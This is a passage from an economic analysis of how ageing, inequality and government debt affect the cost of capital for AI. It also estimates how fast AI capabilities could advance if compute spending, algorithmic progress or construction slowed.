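National saving rates don't yet show the decline expected from ageing. Japan, the oldest of the large economies, saved an average of 28% of its GDP from 2008 to 2017, and the IMF expects it to save 32% in 2026. Italy's rate has risen from 18.7% to 23.8%, while Germany's has fallen from 26.9% to 25.4%. The world rate has risen slightly, from 25.7% to 26.2%. These rates include saving by companies and governments, which could mask a fall in household saving.

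Ageing can also reduce investment, because a country with fewer workers needs fewer new homes, offices and machines. In Asia's developing economies, the saving rate has fallen by 3.8 percentage points since 2008–17, but the investment rate has fallen by 4. The region therefore has slightly more to lend abroad, relative to its GDP.

### Why older populations can make capital cheaper

Auclert and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about private savings by looking at how much wealth people hold instead of how much they save each year. In their framework, the real interest rate settles where the supply of assets equals the demand for them. The supply is government debt, physical capital and the value of future profits, and the demand is the wealth that households and foreigners want to hold in American assets.

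One way to measure the effect of ageing is to take the average wealth and earnings of each age group and change only the number of people in each. Suppose younger adults have $100,000 in wealth and earn $60,000 a year, while older adults have $400,000 and earn $20,000. If older adults make up 40% of the population, average wealth is $220,000 and average earnings are $44,000, a wealth-to-earnings ratio of 5. If their share rises to 50%, average wealth rises to $250,000, average earnings fall to $40,000, and the ratio rises to 6.25. People overall want to hold 25% more wealth relative to their earnings, although people of each age behave as before.

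This calculation, extended to other causes, gives the following effects on the United States between 1950 and 2024.

| Change | Effect on assets demanded or supplied | Effect on real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | demand up by 144% of GDP | –1.09 points |
| Rising inequality | demand up by 121% of GDP | –0.92 points |
| Slower productivity growth | demand up by 89% of GDP | –0.67 points |
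| More foreign investment | demand up by 80% of GDP | –0.71 points |
| Higher profits and rents | supply up by 171% of GDP | +1.22 points |
| More government debt | supply up by 23% of GDP | +0.16 points |

Demand grew much more than supply, and the average real return on American assets fell by about two percentage points, to 4.2%. Auclert and colleagues expect ageing to raise demand by a further 220% of GDP by 2100. Past inequality would add a smaller amount, bringing the total increase to about 300% of GDP. This would lower interest rates by about 1.2 percentage points if supply stayed the same.

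A country's wealth can rise relative to its income even while retirees spend their savings, because slower growth reduces the saving needed to maintain that ratio. If wealth is three times GDP and the economy grows by 4% a year, households need net saving of 12% of GDP to keep the ratio constant. If wealth is six times GDP and growth is 1.5%, they need only 9%. A low saving rate is therefore poor evidence that capital will become expensive. However, new data centres have to be built from each year's production, so a large stock of wealth is little evidence that the world can suddenly build much more.

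Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, reaches a similar result for the advanced economies with a different method. He builds a model in which people work and then retire, and simulates how interest rates respond as lives lengthen, growth slows and governments borrow. Unlike Auclert and colleagues, he follows the economy year by year and lets changes take people by surprise. In the model, the safe real interest rate falls from about 5% in 1970 to 0.6% in 2025, then drifts down by about another half a point over the following decades. The plausible range for 2025 is 0 to 1.2%, and actual long-term real rates were higher, at around 2%.

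Neither study supports the claim that ageing by itself makes capital scarce. Ageing also affects interest rates slowly compared with the growth of training runs. If ageing added 220% of GDP to asset demand at a steady rate between 2024 and 2100, it would lower interest rates by only about 0.1 percentage points between 2026 and 2034. Scaling at the recent pace would pass the savings ceiling in that time.

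### Whether governments tax or borrow

The outlook changes if governments keep borrowing to pay for old age. Auclert and colleagues project that, on current policies, American government debt would rise by more than 500% of GDP by 2100. Investors' demand for assets could absorb the extra debt until about 2075. After that, supply would outgrow demand and interest rates would have to rise. The 2075 estimate doesn't account for the taxes needed to stop the debt growing, which would leave households with less to save.

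With that effect included, the government could eventually stabilise its debt at about 250% of GDP, up from about 100% now, without paying a higher interest rate than in 2024. If investors wanted a larger return to hold so much government debt instead of other assets, the limit would be about 180%. Either way, stabilising the debt would take permanent tax rises or spending cuts worth at least 10% of GDP, and about 12% in the main scenario. Raising the minimum age for pensions and Medicare to 75 would still leave a gap of about 8%. Closing the gap through benefits alone would mean cutting them by about half.

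If the government instead held its debt at today's level, interest rates would fall by nearly a percentage point by 2100. Capital for AI would then be more plentiful than it is now, but workers would pay much higher taxes to support retirees.

Rachel also models advanced economies borrowing to expand pensions. In this scenario, public pension spending reaches 13% of GDP in the 2050s, instead of staying below 8%, and government debt exceeds 170% of GDP. This is one of the three scenarios that raise interest rates most in his model, but on its own it doesn't return them to their levels before the 2008 financial crisis. Rates return to those levels only when several upward pressures combine, including an AI boom and a lasting fear of inflation.

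These models describe the long run, but bond yields can rise much sooner if investors lose confidence in a government's finances. AI companies would then pay more for capital because of government decisions about pensions and taxes.

### Who holds the savings and what they can buy

AI developers can't draw on the whole pool of savings, because many of the institutions that manage it have to limit their risks.

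| Holder | What limits its risks | Likely routes into AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds | Pensions they have to pay for decades | Listed shares, bonds, some private funds |
| Insurers | Future claims, and rules that require more capital against risky assets | Highly rated bonds and loans |
| Sovereign wealth funds, which invest for states | Their government's need for money | Shares, large private stakes, whole projects |
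| Wealthy households | Mostly their own preferences | Start-ups, private funds, listed shares |

An insurer that couldn't prudently buy shares in an unprofitable AI developer might still lend against a data centre that Meta has agreed to rent. The lease lets cautious investors finance AI through debt, as long as Meta stays financially sound. Many savers also finance AI without choosing to, because the main bond indices include hyperscalers' bonds and funds that track those indices have to buy a representative share of the bonds in them.

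Sovereign wealth funds can wait longer for returns than most investors, but their governments may need the money back. The IMF (2026) warned in April that some countries with substantial wealth abroad might have to draw on it, because they had less revenue and more to pay for. It expected this to push up real interest rates worldwide.

Wealth is also much more unequal than income. In American survey data, Auclert and colleagues find that a household with a 10% higher long-term income has about 16% more assets. If that relationship held across a wide range of incomes, a household that earned ten times as much as another would have about 40 times the assets (10^1.6). In a town of 100 households where ten each earn ten times as much as each of the others, those ten would own about 82% of the wealth. They could invest a twentieth of their assets in AI, about 4% of the town's total wealth, even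 if the other ninety opposed it.

Company owners have this power too. A company's managers can spend its profits on data centres without asking anyone but the shareholders, and some technology companies have special shares that let a founder outvote everyone else. Saving by wealthy households also keeps finance cheap, since rising inequality has lowered American interest rates almost as much as ageing has.

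Voters still have a say through taxes, electricity regulation and building permits. They may also have reasons, such as jobs or better medical care, to support projects they wouldn't have chosen to fund. But they have little say over the financing itself, although their pensions may bear some of the losses.

### What AI investment may be crowding out

Crowding out happens when one kind of investment makes another too expensive by raising interest rates or the prices of labour, land, equipment and electricity.

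In August 2025, the economist Neil Dutta argued that AI was crowding out other activity in the United States (Ma, 2025, *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect*). He said that data centres compete with homes for construction workers and materials, and that higher electricity bills leave households with less to spend. He also thought that rising AI share prices kept interest rates up, since a booming stock market gives the Federal Reserve less reason to cut them.

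Dutta's argument is plausible, but he didn't measure the effect. Homebuilders were already cutting back because high mortgage rates had weakened demand. If few people can afford new homes, a builder who moves to a data centre might not have had a home to build anyway. A good test would compare construction wages and housing starts in places that gained data centres with those in similar places that didn't.

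The IMF sees the same pressure on a larger scale. Its October 2026 outlook, as China Securities Journal reports, finds that spending on chips, data centres, power plants and cooling has already raised demand for equipment, construction, land, energy and skilled workers. AI has not yet raised productivity broadly, so for now this spending adds to demand without adding much to what the economy can produce.

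National investment figures are consistent with some crowding out. In its April projections, the IMF put American investment at 21.4% of GDP in both 2025 and 2026. If AI spending rose by 75% to nearly 2% of GDP, its share of GDP grew by about 0.8 points. If all of that increase was in the United States, the share going to other investment must have fallen by about as much. However, some of the money went abroad, and high mortgage rates or weak demand could have reduced other investment even without an AI boom.

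Bond yields are also inconclusive. In October, IMF officials pointed to rising yields and high borrowing costs, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). But the IMF expected oil prices to rise by nearly 41% in 2026 and world inflation to reach 4.7%, and lenders want higher yields when they expect more inflation. In April, the IMF projected that the average long-term real interest rate in seven large economies would fall from 1.2% in 2025 to 0.8% in 2026, then rise to 1.6% in 2027.

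Over the long run, data centres alone should have little effect on interest rates. Auclert and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in the real rate increases the assets people want to hold by about 10% and reduces the value of the assets supplied by about 20%. The change in the rate is then roughly:

- change in rate = percentage increase in assets supplied ÷ 30

American assets are worth 637% of GDP. Data centres worth 10% of GDP would add 1.6% to that total and raise the rate by about 0.05 percentage points. If investors also expected AI to bring in profits worth 100% of GDP, the rate would rise by about 0.5 points. The formula describes the economy after it has adjusted, so a rush to build could raise rates and construction costs by more.

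Any rise in interest rates would probably hurt housing more than AI. Spread evenly over the life of the assets, the big four's 2026 capex costs $157 billion a year at a 10% cost of capital and $162 billion at 11%, an increase of 3%. The monthly payment on a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage rises by 11%, from about $2,400 at 6% interest to $2,660 at 7%. A rate rise that makes a homebuyer give up may therefore barely change a hyperscaler's plans, because most of the cost of AI comes from chips wearing out quickly.

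### Scarce workers make automation more valuable

Ageing also strengthens the case for investing in AI. Suppose an AI system costs $45,000 a year and does the work of one employee. A company has no reason to buy it if the employee costs $40,000, but if a shortage of workers raises that cost to $50,000, the system saves $5,000 a year. An ageing society may therefore rationally put more of its savings into automation than a young one.

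Faster productivity growth would also make old age easier to pay for. Auclert and colleagues consider a case where productivity growth rises to 3% a year, possibly because of AI. In that case, interest rates rise but old-age benefits cost less relative to GDP, and they judge that the overall effect on public finances is positive.

This reply works only if AI can relieve the shortages that ageing causes. Much of the extra work is physical, such as helping people wash, dress and move around. A model that writes software can't do it, although a programmer who loses a job might retrain as a nurse. The general value of automation also doesn't justify any particular training budget. If a cheaper model can automate the same office work, a society short of workers gains nothing by paying for a larger one.

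The timing is uncertain as well. In a favourable scenario the IMF published in October 2026, more AI investment and earlier productivity gains raise world GDP to 0.6% above its main forecast by 2029. On the IMF's earlier GDP projections, that is about $0.9 trillion a year. If the world saves a quarter of the gain, as it usually does, it has roughly $0.2 trillion more to invest, about a fifth of what the industry spent on AI assets in 2026. This would help, but it wouldn't pay for rapid scaling.

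### Why faster growth could raise interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that the mere expectation of rapid AI-driven growth should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. The standard formula is:

- real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption per person ÷ willingness to wait

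Impatience is the return people would want even if they expected no growth. Willingness to wait, which economists call the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, measures how readily people postpone spending in return for a higher interest rate. An extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one point if this elasticity is 1, and by three points if it is one third, the value Auclert and colleagues use.

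Models with retirement and other sources of saving give smaller effects. In Rachel's AI scenario, annual productivity growth is 0.75 percentage points higher for a decade and 0.25 points higher after that, while companies earn higher profit margins and workers receive a smaller share of income. The safe real rate rises by a little over one point over several years.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the same reasoning to infer investors' expectations from the bond market. If investors were confident that AI would soon transform the economy, long-term real rates should already be high. The modest rates of recent years suggest that most investors don't expect this, though bond prices also reflect ageing, inequality and demand for safe assets.

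The effect could be weaker if most of the new income goes to people who are already rich, because they will probably save much of it, which pushes interest rates down. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more.

If real growth raises interest rates, AI needn't become unaffordable, because the growth would also raise incomes and profits. Higher rates are more dangerous if investors expect a boom that never comes, because borrowers then pay more interest without the income to cover it. Governments are especially vulnerable because public debt is close to 100% of world GDP. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would eventually cost them about $1.3 trillion a year, more than the world now spends on AI data centres and chips.

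## Estimating progress if spending on compute slows

If spending on training runs stopped growing, better chips and methods could keep AI improving at about half its recent pace. That assumes methods keep improving as fast as before. If researchers need ever more compute to find better methods, the pace could fall to about a fifth.

Analysts combine the effects of scale and methods in a single quantity:

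- effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP performs as well as a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Suppose a developer spends the same amount on every new training run. Each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing, and methods become three times as efficient:

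- flat spending: 1.37 × 3 = 4.1-fold growth in effective compute a year
- training compute growing fivefold: 5 × 3 = 15-fold growth a year

With flat spending, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take about 20 months instead of 10. The length of the tasks a model can finish would double every 13 months instead of every seven, based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how task length grows with compute.

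### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Most later estimates are higher, as Ho shows in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted a simple relationship:

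- capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama. Each generation used one training recipe, so k could be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within it. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

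The estimate depends heavily on k, which measures how much models improve with more compute. Calculating k from Llama 2 alone implies that better methods produce a fourfold gain each year. Using Llama 3.1 instead implies a 20-fold gain, because its k is lower and methods must therefore explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

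*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, instead measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement fell 60-fold.

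| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Length of tasks completed |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | The most capable models |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, as Ho's best guess |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | Catching up with an existing capability |

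MIRI's range belongs to the author's forecast of about 20-fold for the following year.

Trend lines fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that gain repeated every month for a year, methods would become about 240 million (5¹²) times more efficient.

Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of that model's training compute. Estimates usually include only the small model's compute, which makes the gain look like pure efficiency. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so MIRI's figures are too high for projecting the best models under a flat budget. Rates of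 three- to tenfold are more plausible.

Which value we choose from that range matters less than it seems, because if methods improved faster, progress would speed up in both cases. The last column compares growth in orders of magnitude.

| Yearly gain from methods | Effective compute, flat spending | Effective compute, fivefold compute growth | Pace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 5-fold | 20% |
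| 3-fold | 4.1-fold | 15-fold | 52% |
| 6-fold | 8.2-fold | 30-fold | 62% |
| 10-fold | 14-fold | 50-fold | 67% |

### Why methods may slow down too

The table assumes that progress in methods doesn't depend on compute. This is probably wrong, for two reasons.

Some methods help only large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) started from an estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Experiments that removed the main innovations one by one from small models accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations in the literature accounted for a further gain of less than tenfold.

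Much of the missing gain appeared only as models grew. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparently steady progress from new inventions may therefore come from a few old ones whose benefit grows with scale, and that growth would stop if training runs stopped getting larger. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³.

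Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals compute times whichever is smaller, compute or the quality of methods. If compute is 100, raising the quality of methods from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. They also suggest that progress might continue on a fixed compute budget, because researchers may have found methods that suit large runs only because they expected runs to grow. With a fixed budget, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

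The second reason is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Josephson's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

If progress in methods depends entirely on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the two slow down together. If fivefold growth in compute brings a threefold gain in methods, then 1.37-fold growth brings a gain of only 1.24-fold:

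- 1.37 × 1.24 = 1.7-fold growth in effective compute a year

A tenfold increase would then take more than four years. The 4.1-fold figure is therefore optimistic, and the 1.7-fold figure is pessimistic because it leaves out any progress from researchers thinking harder when compute is short. Nobody has yet measured well how far skilled work can replace experiments.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

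Whitfill and colleagues consider a slowdown milder than a complete halt in spending growth. They use OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assume that after 2030 spending keeps growing at its 2029–30 rate, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

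Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete slows in step with growth in compute, so a model that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A model that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it would arrive three and a half years late. The delays are also longer if additional compute brings diminishing gains in task length, for which there is weak evidence. AI that can complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

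The forecast's most important assumption is that it excludes what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods ever faster without more hardware. Growth in the number of human researchers affects the forecast less. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

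The starting trend may also be too slow. Ho and colleagues note signs that task length began doubling every four months in 2024, instead of every seven. If that continued until 2028, every milestone would arrive sooner, although a slowdown would still delay each one relative to the faster trend. OpenAI's compute spending hasn't slowed so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that it was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because the forecast slowdown starts later.

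### When money is available but construction takes longer

Scaling can slow even if investors remain willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that it will slow because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent $30 million of computing almost immediately, but a data centre costing $10 billion or more takes two or three years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years.

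Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see how one generation of models sells before they pay for a much larger one, and they will have to wait longer if each generation takes longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning and deployment. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer waits would push that back to about 2035, though Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large.

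This argument is stronger on construction than on investors. A developer can commit to many years of computing before its next models have earned anything, as Anthropic has with $900.9 billion of purchases and leases. A company can also start getting permits for one site while still building another. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though few projects move that fast.

Growth in AI chip sales has slowed somewhat. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Training runs can still grow faster than this for a year or two if developers give them a larger share of their chips.

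### How GPT-5 used less training compute

A smaller training run doesn't necessarily mean lower spending. GPT-5's final run in 2025 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, twice Grok 4's total, if OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier releases.

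OpenAI concentrated on post-training instead. Its spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

Shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning could let a developer train an equally good model with less compute in total. Suppose the developer would normally use 100 units on pre-training and 2 on reinforcement learning. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, halving the pre-training shortens the tasks the model can complete by 27%. Putting 20 of the saved units into reinforcement learning increases that stage elevenfold, and the total still falls from 102 units to 72. If the extra reinforcement learning lengthens the tasks by at least 37%, the smaller run produces a model that is at least as good. Repeating the shift works less well, because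 reinforcement learning is no longer a small part of the total.

Some of the cost can also move to inference. If a developer saves $200 million on training but its model then reasons for longer, adding a tenth of a cent to the cost of each answer, the extra spending cancels the saving after 200 billion answers. At its mid-2025 traffic, ChatGPT would give that many answers in about 80 days.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6 once it had learned to scale post-training productively. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the prediction remains unconfirmed without an estimate of their training compute.

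GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In February 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the most likely explanation. This suggests that models could keep improving with smaller training runs, but it is weaker evidence that they could do so on flat budgets, because developers were spending much more on experiments at the time.

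### Whether efficiency saves money

Efficiency gains lower total spending only if use grows more slowly than costs fall, and so far AI use has grown faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, quotes an estimate from the prices of open models that efficiency improves about threefold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Hardware also improves 1.37-fold a year, so the cost of a given level of AI falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The amount of AI work that this spending could buy at a fixed level of quality has therefore grown about 16-fold a year.

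Falling costs didn't cause all of this growth, because Anthropic also released better models, found new customers and raised money from investors. A cleaner test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model and measure how much more customers used it. But the figures show that efficiency has not been reducing the industry's spending.

Competition gives developers another reason to spend the savings. At MIRI's rates, a rival could match a $490 million training run a year later for $8 million to $31 million. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year. Because rivals can catch up quickly and cheaply, developers have less time to earn back a model's cost and are under pressure to build the next one to stay ahead.

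Efficiency is more likely to save money when the amount of work is limited. A company that uses AI to sort a million customer emails a month has no reason to buy more sorting when the price halves. Research has no such limit. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start.

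### Whether AI can do the research instead

If AI could improve its own methods fast enough, developers would need less growth in spending. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stayed fixed. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better methods. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

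- the return to research, or growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index
- the number of index points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, and set the third at 6.5. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

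One estimate of the actual figure is based on reports from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

A loop of that strength still helps. If researchers double algorithmic efficiency, the better models lead to roughly another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.3, and so on, for a total of more than two doublings. But the effect fades without a continued supply of people or money.

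This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. The fourfold gain is also very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, and a twofold gain would imply only 4% per point. The benefit per point is probably rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

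Tests of AI agents suggest that they run out of easy improvements quickly. METR had them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, with each 1% gain taking about $2,500 worth of labour.

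Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance it wouldn't. Ho thinks it probably would, because methods that greatly improve models without larger training runs seem hard to find, but he doesn't rule out an explosion. Better practice material for reinforcement learning might be an exception, because AI could help produce it and it may depend less on the size of the run.

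Even AI agents that could successfully do research would need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. A developer that replaced a $1 million research team with $400,000 of computing would save money at first. But if the agents' work was worth more than it cost, the developer would have good reason to run ten times as many, which would raise its research compute bill to $4 million.
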